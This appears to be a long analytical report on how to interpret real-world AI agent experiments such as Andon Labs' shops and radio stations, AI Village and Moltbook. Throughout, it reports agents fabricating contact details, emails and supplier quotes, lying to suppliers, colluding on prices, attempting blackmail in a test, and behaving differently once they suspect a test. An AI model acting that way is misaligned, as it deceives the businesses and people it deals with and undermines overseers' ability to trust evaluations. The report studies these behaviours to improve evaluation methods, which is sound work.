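Andon Labs says its purpose is public education. Petersson told Sources that most people think of AIs as just chatbots, and that he wants to point to a real-world example that is plainly more than that. He hopes the store will get people to think about AI employers while humans can still influence what happens. In its account of the dismissal, the company wrote that it wanted humans to be happy in a future with AI managers, and that termination was among the most sensitive parts of the relationship to study.

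Selecting these episodes need not involve bad faith. Andon Labs itself reported that Luna "needed a nudge from us", along with many of the other facts that undercut the headlines. But a sincere wish to show that agents are more than chatbots favours the same episodes as a wish for publicity. Both favour a dismissal, which makes the point in one sentence, over months of failing to notice an absent employee.

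The educational message can also overstate the facts. At the conference in June, Petersson described agents running real businesses without human decision-makers. About a month later, the best-known decision at one of those businesses depended on a question and information from humans.

There is some evidence that a company that sells evaluations will publicize results that reflect badly on its customers. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs on Project Vend, yet Petersson said publicly that in the simulated vending business, Claude models lied to suppliers and coordinated prices with rivals far more than other frontier models did. He called OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "basically clean". AI labs can also benefit from results they didn't produce, because they can share the comparisons they win and ignore the rest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared GPT-5.5's results on the benchmark in a post that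 mocked Anthropic.

AI Digest, the organisation behind AI Village, says it wants to inform the public about what AI can do and how it tends to behave. It describes the Village's events as existence proofs and tells readers to be cautious about generalising. But it also depends on people finding the project worth watching and funding. More funding allowed it to run the agents for four hours a day instead of two. It offers a newsletter of monthly highlights, and even if the highlights are accurate, a reader who relies on them will overestimate how eventful the Village is.

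Journalists have their own reasons to cover the dismissal rather than the handbook. Barmann (2026) is unusually open in conceding that coverage of the store serves Andon Labs' interests. The article also remarks that people seemed to have led Luna to its decision, although its headline, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, attributes the firing to the AI.

### Summaries written by a model

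AI Digest's staff can't read everything 19 models write, so an AI model helps write the summaries. The public timeline of the Village in 2025 includes short accounts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with a warning that it might contain inaccuracies.

For the goal of reducing poverty, AI Digest's timeline records that the agents emailed more than 50 charities and got no responses. For the puzzle game, it mentions a campaign of more than 120 emails with "some early engagement signals". Neither summary mentions that most of the emails contained false statements, which turned out to be the most important fact about them. The account of the poverty goal also omits the two replies from Heifer International, unless they came after Sonnet wrote it. (Sonnet 4.5 was one of the agents that sent the emails, although there is no sign that it was protecting itself.)

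The timeline's entry for the merchandise contest reports that technical trouble prevented Gemini 2.5 Pro from listing any products, but as described earlier, Gemini had a store and made four sales. A researcher who used the timeline to choose which weeks to examine closely would have started out believing that Gemini had failed more completely than it did, and might have passed over the emails.

### What a denominator adds

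The operators' search for deliberate deception partly corrects for this selection because it covered a large body of text, not just the memorable weeks. Before the search, Tekofsky had written that the staff had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours without noticing one "smoking gun", a case where an agent stated an intention to lie and then lied. The search of 109,000 reasoning summaries found 64 such cases, including some where agents reported fake web addresses or actions they had never taken.

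Some of the 64 may date from after Tekofsky's earlier statement, but the staff had been watching for lies and had probably missed many. Selecting memorable episodes can hide a problem as well as exaggerate one. It hid this one because a fake web address in a routine report is too dull to notice.

Knowing the number of items searched lets readers calculate a rate, which here is 64 in 109,000, or about one in 1,700. That rate rules out the idea that Village agents constantly announce plans to deceive, and the operators could compare it with the rate for next year's models.

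Dividing the number of lies by all 109,000 summaries understates how often agents lie when they have the chance, because many of the summaries must concern clicks, scrolling and other steps where there was nothing to lie about. To find out how often an agent invents a web address it can't find, researchers would have to count the times it needed one and couldn't find it. That count is much smaller than 109,000, so the rate would be much higher.

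The numerator is also uncertain, because the search relied on stated intent. The staff found no stated intent behind the false emails to charities, the Village's most serious case of fabrication, so a search of this kind could miss it. Tekofsky likewise concludes that agents can deceive without showing intent in their reasoning. The search also used summaries of the reasoning, which may omit revealing sentences.

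Some false statements only show up when a reader compares two messages. *The Best Lack All Conviction* records that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mistook a comment on another agent's blog for one on its own, and introduced the comment with "As I mentioned earlier". Only the other agent had mentioned it, 12 minutes before.

The count might also be too high. OpenAI's o3 often made up placeholder data when it couldn't find real data, and later forgot that the placeholders were fake. An agent that writes "I'll use a made-up name for now" has stated an intention to fabricate, but it may have meant to replace the name later.

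People can estimate how many cases an automated search missed by reading a random sample of the material it didn't flag, but for rare behaviour the sample has to be large. If a sample of 1,000 remaining summaries contained no further cases, the true share of cases among the remaining summaries could still be as high as 0.37%, by the method used earlier for Claudius. Across the whole collection, that would mean about 400 missed cases, six times as many as the search found.

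### People behind the agents on Moltbook

The human contribution was at least on record in Luna's case, but readers of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in early 2026, often couldn't tell whether humans had contributed.

Most of Moltbook's agents used OpenClaw, the scaffold from the app experiment, which can give an agent access to everything on its owner's computer. Clark, who works at Anthropic, described the site in *Import AI 443* on 1 February as tens of thousands of agents in a conversation "driven by AI agents, rather than people". Popular posts discussed whether agents should relate to Claude as a god and how it felt to switch from one underlying model to another. Clark compared the site to the Wright brothers' first flights but did not estimate how much of the writing came from the agents themselves.

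An owner could choose an agent's personality, suggest a topic or dictate a post. A person could also post directly while posing as an agent. When researchers at the security company Wiz got into the site's database in early February, they found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, and no check that an "agent" was an AI. The 1.5 million figure was therefore useless as a denominator.

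Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human influence from the timing of agents' posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone tends to post in a steady rhythm, and human intervention makes the timing less regular. None of the viral episodes Li examined began with an account that was clearly acting on its own.

Timing is only indirect evidence. An irregular rhythm suggests that somebody prompted the agent, but not what they asked for, and an owner can write "found a religion" into the agent's instructions without changing the rhythm. Still, the result shows that the most widely shared posts were bad evidence of what agents do when left alone. The selection of those posts was also extreme, since readers on the site and then on other networks passed on the few that sounded most like a machine waking up.

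Clark's broader point survives this. Many agents really were reading and answering one another on a public site, whoever had started the conversation.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Animal researchers made a similar mistake fifty years earlier. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams taught apes to use signs and reported that the apes seemed to form sentences. One team raised a chimpanzee called Nim and analysed more than 19,000 of his combinations of signs, which appeared to follow rules. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), Terrace, Petitto and colleagues reported that videotapes had overturned this conclusion. Most of Nim's combinations came just after his teacher had signed a prompt. Researchers could not have learned this from a list of Nim's signs alone, just as readers of the sentence "Luna fired an employee" cannot tell who asked Luna to reread the handbook.

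In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare the ape studies with research on scheming by AI systems. Many of them work at UK AISI, which tests AI systems for scheming. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They see the same weaknesses in much of the research on scheming and want it to continue with more rigorous methods.

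Their criticism applies to laboratory tests as well as stories from deployments. A designed test can hide selection that happened before the first counted run. Anthropic's blackmail result came from 100 runs rather than a single anecdote, but the researchers had first revised some of their prompts to make misbehaviour more likely. If a team tries fifty scenarios and reports the most alarming one, the rate from 100 runs is precise for that scenario but excludes the other 49.

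Part of this criticism has good answers. The blackmail study included control conditions, and testers can rerun the same model from the same starting point, which nobody could do with Nim. The charge about human traits is harder to settle. "Blackmail" describes what the message would do to the executive who received it, but "scheming" implies something about the model's aims that the transcript may not show.

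The consequences of being wrong also differ. Someone who wrongly dismissed the ape studies would have missed a remarkable fact about chimpanzees, but a developer who wrongly dismisses early signs of scheming may release a dangerous model. That risk is a reason to publish an alarming transcript before anyone knows how common the behaviour is, and to include the number of runs and scenarios the transcript came from, which takes the researchers almost no work.

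## How fast do the findings go out of date?

A published episode may involve a model that nobody can use any more, even if the report gives an honest count of runs. One example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which claimed in one episode to be wearing a blazer.

### The Village in 2025 and 2026

Tekofsky compared AI Village's agents from early and late 2025 and found large differences. OpenAI's o3 regularly left its goals to work on spreadsheets, and it made up a phone and a budget as well as the contact list. GPT-5.2 did neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent days believing it was trapped, while Gemini 3 Pro carried on through setbacks without expressing distress. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 8 of each.

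The chess and museum figures are the fairer comparison because both agents had the same goal at the same time in much the same scaffold. But the figures measure output rather than quality. The only checkmates in the tournament came from agents that used the chess program Stockfish instead of choosing their own moves.

Comparing spring with winter is harder because during the year the operators doubled the agents' working hours, closed the chat to viewers and changed the instructions after several failures. An agent that has been told not to email strangers has fewer chances to lie to them. GPT-5.2's clean record also covered only a few weeks, since it came out in December 2025, whereas o3 had been in the Village for months.

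The newer models had their own oddities. When asked to empty its inbox, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once. During the chess tournament, it seemed to believe that its computer was being operated by a human who was getting slow and needed coffee.

Tekofsky expected another leap in 2026. The Village's reports from that year mostly cover single episodes, so they show that some failures continued but not whether they became rarer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was still blaming its tools in November, so findings about an old model stay relevant as long as someone still runs it.

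The agents' work has also changed again. Kozobarich reports that the agents now choose their own goals every few weeks, and that these have included philosophical conversations with humans and a bot that fetches NASA's picture of the day. A count of abandoned goals from 2026 would therefore be hard to compare with one from 2025.

### Models that nobody can rerun

The first shop ran for about a month in spring 2025, and Anthropic published its report on 27 June. By then the company had released Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 3.7 remained available for less than eight months after the report.

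According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model simply fail. The page's dates cover several of the episodes and tests discussed so far:

| Evidence | Claude model | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| The Vending-Bench run that wrote to the FBI | 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 |
| Project Vend, first phase | 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 |
| The blackmail scenario | Opus 4 | 15 June 2026 |
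| Project Vend, second phase | Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | 15 June and 30 November 2026 |
| The thank-you email to Rob Pike | Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 (planned) |
| The made-up phone number | Opus 4.6 | Not before 5 February 2027 |

These dates apply to platforms Anthropic operates. Other platforms set their own, and Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026) listed 28 April as the end date for Sonnet 3.7, about two months later than Anthropic's.

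Model retirement affects constructed evaluations as much as public experiments. Nobody outside Anthropic can now check the figure of 96 blackmail attempts in 100 runs by rerunning the model that produced it. The logs still prove that the logged behavior happened, but finding out why through experiments requires the original model.

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hopes to make past models public again. Until then, its staff may be able to repeat the old experiments, but outsiders can't. But anyone who has downloaded an open model's weights can keep using them, so the gpt-oss-20b agent that supplied four invented names could still be tested today.

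Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Researchers can repeat a short test many times in 60 days, but they would hardly have time to plan, run and analyse another month-long experiment in a shop.

### How constructed tests age

A test with fixed questions stops being useful once most models get nearly everything right. In *Claude Opus 4.8 Capabilities and Reactions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, "basically saturated and noise". The number of questions alone gives a score of 94% a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the test can't show that a model scoring 95% is better than one scoring 93%.

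Designers can make a harder version of a test, but its scores can't be compared with older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives an example from Finance Agent, which tests research on company filings. The same model, Opus 4.7, scored 63.4% on one version and 51.5% on the next.

Tests also go out of date when they depend on software and data that other people maintain. Anthropic found that roughly a quarter of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a test of office work, were impossible to complete as published. To keep the other tasks stable, it froze the financial data and software they rely on, which raised scores by about three points. Model settings can also become unavailable. Many researchers used to fix a model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, but newer Claude models reject requests to change it.

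Still, a test that isn't saturated can produce a new result within days of a model's release. Vending-Bench 2, the year-long version of Andon Labs' simulated business, is far from saturated. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, while Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000.

Vending-Bench is also fairly cheap to rerun. One simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Six runs of Opus 5.5 therefore cost about $2,900, with no need for staff to restock a physical machine.

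### A new model that did worse

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, six weeks after Opus 4.7. It beat its predecessor on nearly all of the company's capability tests, so a reader would reasonably have expected it to run a better vending business. These are the final balances that Anthropic reports at two levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Max effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
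| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

The drop at Max effort is unlikely to be bad luck. Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,181 for Opus 4.7's average over five runs, and the drop is almost seven times that.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high, often left the machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

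Anthropic says it had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, then found that this training contributed to dishonesty. It removed the training for Opus 4.8. The new model was easier for others to cheat and still did some price-fixing, but Andon Labs found none of the lies to suppliers or attempts to control competitors that it had seen in recent Claude models.

Andon Labs suspects that memory also contributed. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so its context filled up faster and the scaffold had to condense its history more than twice as often. This could explain why Opus 4.8 did better at the lower effort setting, while Opus 4.7 did worse there. But memory can't fully explain the results, because Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 at both settings.

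Later models did not clearly beat Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5, released in June, also did worse than Opus 4.7 at every effort level. Opus 5 passed Opus 4.7 in July, but only by $245, far less than the margin of error for either model. In September, Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5, though the difference may be due to chance.

The trend line in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* shows none of this. It rises by $822 a month and fits its data very well, but it is drawn only through models that set a record when they came out, so it can't go down. The line is a fair guide to what the best model will earn next year, but not to whether an upgrade will help a particular shop.

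A real shop would be a poor way to find this out, for the same reasons the café's two managers were hard to compare.

Reruns can also be less reliable because models can learn about a public test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese summary of a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the Vending-Bench paper during its run, including how the simulation calculates demand. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a set-up and that a customer's complaint was a test question. It placed only small orders, paid about 40% more for the same goods, and finished twelfth with $9,628.

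The leak may have lowered Fable 5.2's score by making the model too cautious, whereas people usually worry that leaked tests raise scores. Andon Labs thinks caution was only part of the reason. Either way, the test was not quite the same for Fable 5.2 as it would be for a model without prior information about it.

### What expires

Claims that models do not do something go out of date fastest. In November 2026, peralice published evidence that models often do not stop cheating even when it is obvious that they are being tested. Four days later, Fable 5.2 came out, and it cheated much less when told about the test.

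Rankings, including those of honesty, go out of date almost as fast. Petersson judged GPT-5.5 favourably in June, and the later GPT-6 Astra never lied in the simulated business either. In September, GPT-6 Sol became the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Petersson's judgement of GPT-5.5 may still be right, but within three months it no longer held for OpenAI's models in general.

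The behavior of Claude models changed back and forth between releases. Lying to suppliers stopped with Opus 4.8 and returned twelve days later with Fable 5. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other agents. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but kept lying to suppliers. A model being newer is therefore weak evidence that it is more honest.

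Some claims about what agents can't do still held in late 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and run them in the real world. The first businesses listed in December had made between zero and four sales each, and all were losing money. Same Day Funeral Programs had lost the most, at $503. Both results need a date when quoted, because a single success by a new model would overturn them.

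Existence proofs don't expire, but an old one may no longer be a useful warning about the agents people use now.

### Which failures came back?

One way to find out is to look for the failures of 2025 in the deployments of 2026, most of which used newer models and different scaffolds:

| Failure in 2025 | Closest case in 2026 | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius invents a colleague, and Village agents invent testimonials | The app agent gives Apple a made-up phone number | Yes |
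| Claudius announces the end of discount codes, then offers them again | Luna loses track of its own staff handbook | Yes |
| Customers talk Claudius into bad deals | A customer claims a 99% discount at the café and gets instructions for redeeming it | Yes |
| Village agents waste strangers' time with unwanted email | Mona sends suppliers several "EMERGENCY" emails | Yes |
| o3 leaves its goal to look for a spreadsheet | DeepSeek-V3.2 writes protocols instead of playing games it mostly can't see | Doubtful |
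| Claudius takes itself for a human | Mythos 5 takes real people for simulated ones | In a very different form |

The table can't show how often any of these failures happen, and it is biased towards "yes" because it was made by looking for matches. But the first four rows are good evidence that those failures don't come from one model or one badly written prompt. An operator who had read only the reports from 2025 would have been right to prepare for all four failures.

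Fabrication is the clearest case of a finding that still holds, since it also turned up in tests of the newest models. When peralice checked Fable 5.2's solutions, the numbers the model had reported differed slightly from those in its code. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers.

Some of the newer fabrications look more deliberate, however. The Village's staff found no stated intention behind the false emails to charities, but in one simulated year Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these lower prices were what its previous distributor had charged. In another, it told a new supplier that it was already getting a discount that its existing supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched the price. Andon Labs rules out ordinary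 misremembering by counting a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

The two kinds of fabrication probably need different remedies. Letting an agent leave a field blank might stop it from inventing a phone number, but wouldn't discourage it from inventing a quote that brings the price down. The finding that agents make things up has held from 2025 to 2026 partly because it is broad enough to cover both kinds.

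The last row of the table has the same problem. "Agents can be wrong about their own situation" is true of both Claudius and Mythos 5, but a safeguard against Claudius's error, such as reminding the agent that it is an AI, would not prevent Mythos 5's. A failure has to be described narrowly enough that a new model might not have it. "Invents a required detail on a form instead of asking" is narrow enough. Opus 4.6 did this, and Anthropic has promised to keep that model available until at least February 2027.

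## Can an episode be turned into a repeatable test?

Kapoor and colleagues have released the log of the agent that invented the phone number. Researchers could use it for a forked replay, copying the run just before the agent has to enter a number in Apple's form and continuing it many times, with and without the warning about unnecessary requests for help. They would need a working imitation of the form.

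Andon Labs has already tried the method on one of its radio stations.

### A song on Backlink Broadcast

In May 2026, Android Authority reported that Andon Labs had four AI models each running a radio station. All four had started with the same instruction to develop a personality, earn money and treat the broadcast as endless. Gemini, which ran Backlink Broadcast, played "Erika", the best-known marching song of the German army under the Nazis, when a listener requested it. Other listeners objected, and on 6 June the agent apologised on air, saying in German that the song had slipped through as supposed folk music.

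That incident shows that an AI disc jockey can do this. Petersson wanted to know how often it would happen, but he could not set up a million radio stations to find out. His team did the following instead:

1. Copy the station, including everything the agent had read and done up to the request.
2. Put a model in charge of the copy, with simulated surroundings from that point on.
3. Make the same request and record whether the model plays the song.
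4. Go back to the copied moment and repeat, with the same model or another one.

Petersson's slides give the results of 25 trials per model. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of them and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

The replay also provides a clue about the cause. Petersson reports that in some trials, Gemini's reasoning mentioned the song's historical baggage and the need to be very careful, and Gemini then played it anyway. Ignorance of the song's history, which the agent blamed in its apology, was therefore not the problem in those trials, and telling the agent more about the song might not have helped.

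### How much do 25 trials settle?

The difference between Gemini and the other models is unlikely to be due to chance. If Gemini played the song in 13 of its 25 trials, the chance of a gap that large between two models with the same true rate is below one in 10,000. The replay can't distinguish Opus 4.8 from GPT-5.5, and it doesn't show that either would always refuse.

After 25 refusals in a row, the true rate at which the model plays the song could still be as high as about 11%, using a one-sided 95% bound. A model that plays the song with probability *p* refuses 25 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^25, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/25). (The two-sided intervals used earlier for single runs would allow 14%.) At a rate of 10%, a station that received ten such requests would have a 65% chance of playing the song at least once. To lower the bound to 1%, Andon Labs would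 need 299 refusals in a row.

For Gemini, 13 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate between 31% and 72%. That is enough to show that the behaviour was not a one-off for this model, which no one could have learned from the original broadcast.

All these rates apply to one request at one moment. OpenAI also replays real conversations in its deployment simulation, but it picks them at random, whereas Andon Labs picked this moment because the agent had done something wrong. The rates therefore don't show how often AI radio stations broadcast Nazi songs.

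### What the copy keeps and what it loses

A forked replay keeps the agent's real history, including the station's earlier broadcasts, messages and running jokes, and whatever in them made the agent more or less willing to play the song. A test designer would have to invent this history and would probably make it too tidy.

In the real incident, listeners complained and the agent apologised. After a fork, another model or a script has to play those listeners, and Petersson admits that nobody can imitate real customers perfectly. This matters little when testing the agent's immediate decision about whether to play a song, but it would matter a great deal when testing whether the agent had learned from the complaints a month later.

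The replay also may not have used the model that caused the incident. Android Authority lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model behind Backlink Broadcast in May, but the replay used Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Petersson does not say which version was running when the song played. If it was 3.1 Pro, the figure of about half applies to a related model. Replaying the request with the original model would be much closer to the rechallenge test that doctors use for suspected drug reactions.

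The other three models took over a history that one of Gemini's models had written. In the fund-manager experiments, some models copied the habits they found in an inherited history and others recovered from them. So Grok might be more or less likely to play the song on its own station than on Gemini's.

Finally, all the trials start from the same history. Repeating them shows how much can vary after the fork, but not what would have happened on a station with different listeners or a different first week. To find that out, Andon Labs would have to fork many stations, or at least fork at many different moments, and make comparable requests each time.

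### Do the models notice?

Petersson says that forking dramatically reduces models' awareness of being in a simulation, and that for the first few turns they can't possibly know. The second claim is close to a matter of logic, because if the copy is exact, the model receives the same text at the fork as it would have on air, and nothing in that text can reveal the simulation. The model may still suspect a test, as Gemini 3 Pro did in AI Village, but it would have had the same suspicion in the real setting.

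This argument works well for the song because the agent decides almost immediately, but it gets weaker with each simulated reply. It is also weaker from the start for a model that is given another model's history, because the earlier messages may not read like its own.

Petersson gave no figures for the reduction in awareness, but he gave a demonstration. Just before his talk, he copied the San Francisco store, and on stage he asked the copied agent whether it thought it was in a simulation. It replied that it was running "a very real store". In his experience, models that suspect a simulation say so outright, while the others usually treat the question as philosophical.

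That is one reply from one agent, whose history consisted of running a real store, and the reply may be a poor guide to what affects the agent's behaviour. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog criticises both of the usual ways to measure a test's realism. Looking for stated suspicion misses suspicion that the model never expresses, and asking the model afterwards is hard to interpret because nobody knows how well models judge realism. The blog proposes pairing test transcripts with transcripts from real use and measuring how often the test looks more realistic. Andon Labs could do the same with its forks, since it has the real continuation of every run it copies.

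The answer matters more for newer models than for the four in the replay. In peralice's experiment, one line about a benchmark made Fable 5.2 cheat far less. If a similar model noticed the fork, its refusals would be weak evidence of how it would run a station.

Petersson also told the copied store agent to delete everything on its computer, and it refused. An agent that suspected it was being tested would probably have refused too.

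### Running a goal again

AI Village's operators have used a simpler method, setting the same goal again with one thing changed. For example, they repeated the games contest without the shared chat. Tekofsky concludes that sharing information had helped the agents that copied others' choices score higher totals than they would have alone, although it spoiled the competition.

This control doesn't require copying any agent's memory or simulating any websites. But a rerun repeats the whole week, so chance can affect the result at many more points than in a fork that starts seconds before the decision. Tekofsky does not report how many times the operators repeated the contest.

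In the reruns, a single agent typically did about as well as the whole group, which suggests that cooperation hindered the agents roughly as much as it helped them. Tekofsky mentions only "a few experiments" and gives no scores, so the reruns can't show whether working as a group helps with some goals and hurts with others.

Researchers could use a fork to answer narrower questions about the Village. For the contact list that never existed, they could copy the chat just before o3 mentioned it, continue half the copies with o3's message and half without, and count how often the agents in each half start searching for a list. They could also add an early correction from a person to see whether it stops the search.

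### Two Claudes left alone overnight

Sometimes an episode already matches a constructed test that somebody ran for another reason. One such episode is the all-night messaging between Claudius and its manager, Seymour Cash, in Anthropic's Project Vend. In one exchange, Seymour announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of progress towards an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. Claudius congratulated it in the same style.

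In a footnote to its report on the shop, Anthropic says this might remind readers of its system card for Claude 4. The card has a section on conversations between two copies of the model, including what it calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to end up in from many different starting points. According to the forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, this happens in about 100% of open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude 4. After enough turns, the copies exchange thanks, spiritual phrases and silence. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish, who work at Anthropic, the interviewer describes the pattern as a feedback loop that ends in something like Buddhism.

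Each finding makes the other more convincing. The shop's prompts about revenue targets can't be the whole explanation, because copies of Claude drifted in a similar way without a shop. The drift also isn't only a product of artificial conversations, because it appeared between two agents assigned to sell snacks. The shop happened to have the same conditions as the test, since Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, had a private channel, and had few customers to interrupt them at night.

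The match isn't perfect, because the shop agents celebrated imaginary business triumphs, whereas the copies in the test fell into meditative silence. The test's rate can't be applied to the shop either. "About 100%" describes conversations with no set task, and Anthropic says only that the shop exchanges happened "sometimes", without giving a number of nights. The similarity between the two settings also doesn't establish the cause, for which the forum post offers three possible explanations.

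In this case the constructed test came first. Anyone who had read the system card before phase two could have predicted that two Claude agents with a private channel might go off topic overnight, but they would have learned only from the shop that firmer prompting could stop it.

### Giving an agent somebody else's research question

Some tasks, such as research, are too long and open-ended to fork or score automatically. A developer can submit AI-written papers to a conference, but the reviews are unreliable. When the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

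CRUX, the project behind the app experiment, tried another approach, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the main question of a good research paper that hasn't been published yet, so it can't look up the answer. It works on the question without seeing the paper. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same problem, then review the result as they would a conference submission.

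The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether the personalities that language models adopt can be broken down into separate, controllable traits. The other is about building a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8, in the OpenClaw scaffold, had six days for each paper, including a 24-hour extension, with $3,000 for model fees and a separate compute budget.

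The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers found their first ideas reasonable. But the agents gave up those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying something new, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

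Two failures out of two would be compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 78%, by the same one-sided method as before. We learn more from the reviews and logs, which show why the papers failed and that neither came close to acceptance.

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the first agent's failures, the researchers repeated the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The second agent also ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new, although it did find a real dataset, whereas the first had mostly used artificial ones. It also spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, the opposite of the first agent's budget problem. The check changed both the model and the scaffold, but the second agent failed in much the same way, so the failures probably don't come from one faulty scaffold.

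The reviewers, who were also co-authors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge as a further bias that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely any time soon. In their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team in future. Before sharing any results from this study, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Most of those who answered also wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

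I doubt that bias explains the rejections. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and the agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Bias could more easily have affected the researchers' explanation for the rejections. They blame a lack of creativity and judgement, while some of their co-authors think the agents committed to a conclusion too early. The instructions also required a paper, with no option to report failure, which may have led one agent to write up a negative result.

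The essay's title is broader than its evidence, which covers two models from mid-2026, Opus 4.8 on two questions and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in this kind of research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

Other researchers can repeat the design with new models, but they can't keep the same questions for long. The paper on personalities is already public, so a later model may have been trained on the answer. Each new round will need unpublished papers, and if scores rise, it will be hard to tell whether the agents improved or the questions got easier.

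### What should an evaluator report?

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations, based on the app experiment and a survey of earlier projects. Each deals with a particular weakness but leaves part of it unsolved:

| Recommendation | Weakness it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Say exactly what the evaluation measures | Readers take one result as support for different claims | One run may still be a poor measure of it |
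| Record when, how and why people stepped in | Human help can pass for the agent's own ability | Nobody knows how the agent would have done without the help |
| Analyse the logs and release them | A bare result hides how the agent got there, and outsiders can't check it | Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so readers will miss things |
| Monitor the agent as it works | People find harmful actions too late | A monitor can overlook a plausible falsehood |
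| Do dry runs | Faults in the setup can look like faults in the agent | A rehearsed setup may flatter the agent compared with ordinary use |
| Report the cost | An agent may fail only because its budget was too small | One budget doesn't show what a larger one would achieve |

Carlini's C compiler shows why the first recommendation is useful. It was impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task. It was less impressive as software for other people to use, and users complained that it failed on "hello world", one of the simplest programs. Much of the argument about the project came from people judging it by different standards.

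The researchers who ran the shadow evaluations followed most of this advice. They reported three kinds of intervention, including the extra day and a request to rewrite the papers more clearly. They also reported having to work around a bug in OpenClaw that reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times. This record lets readers ask whether the resets caused the failures. The researchers think they didn't, because the two papers had similar flaws despite the different number of resets.

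Even an evaluator who follows all six recommendations can't say how often a behaviour occurs or which of two agents is better. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, noting that two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. The internet also changes between runs, so a later agent may find hints that weren't available to an earlier one.

The recommendations don't ask evaluators to report how many tasks or episodes they considered before choosing the one they published, but a report of the song replay should include that number too. Petersson gives the number of trials per model, but not how many other moments Andon Labs copied and replayed before choosing this one.
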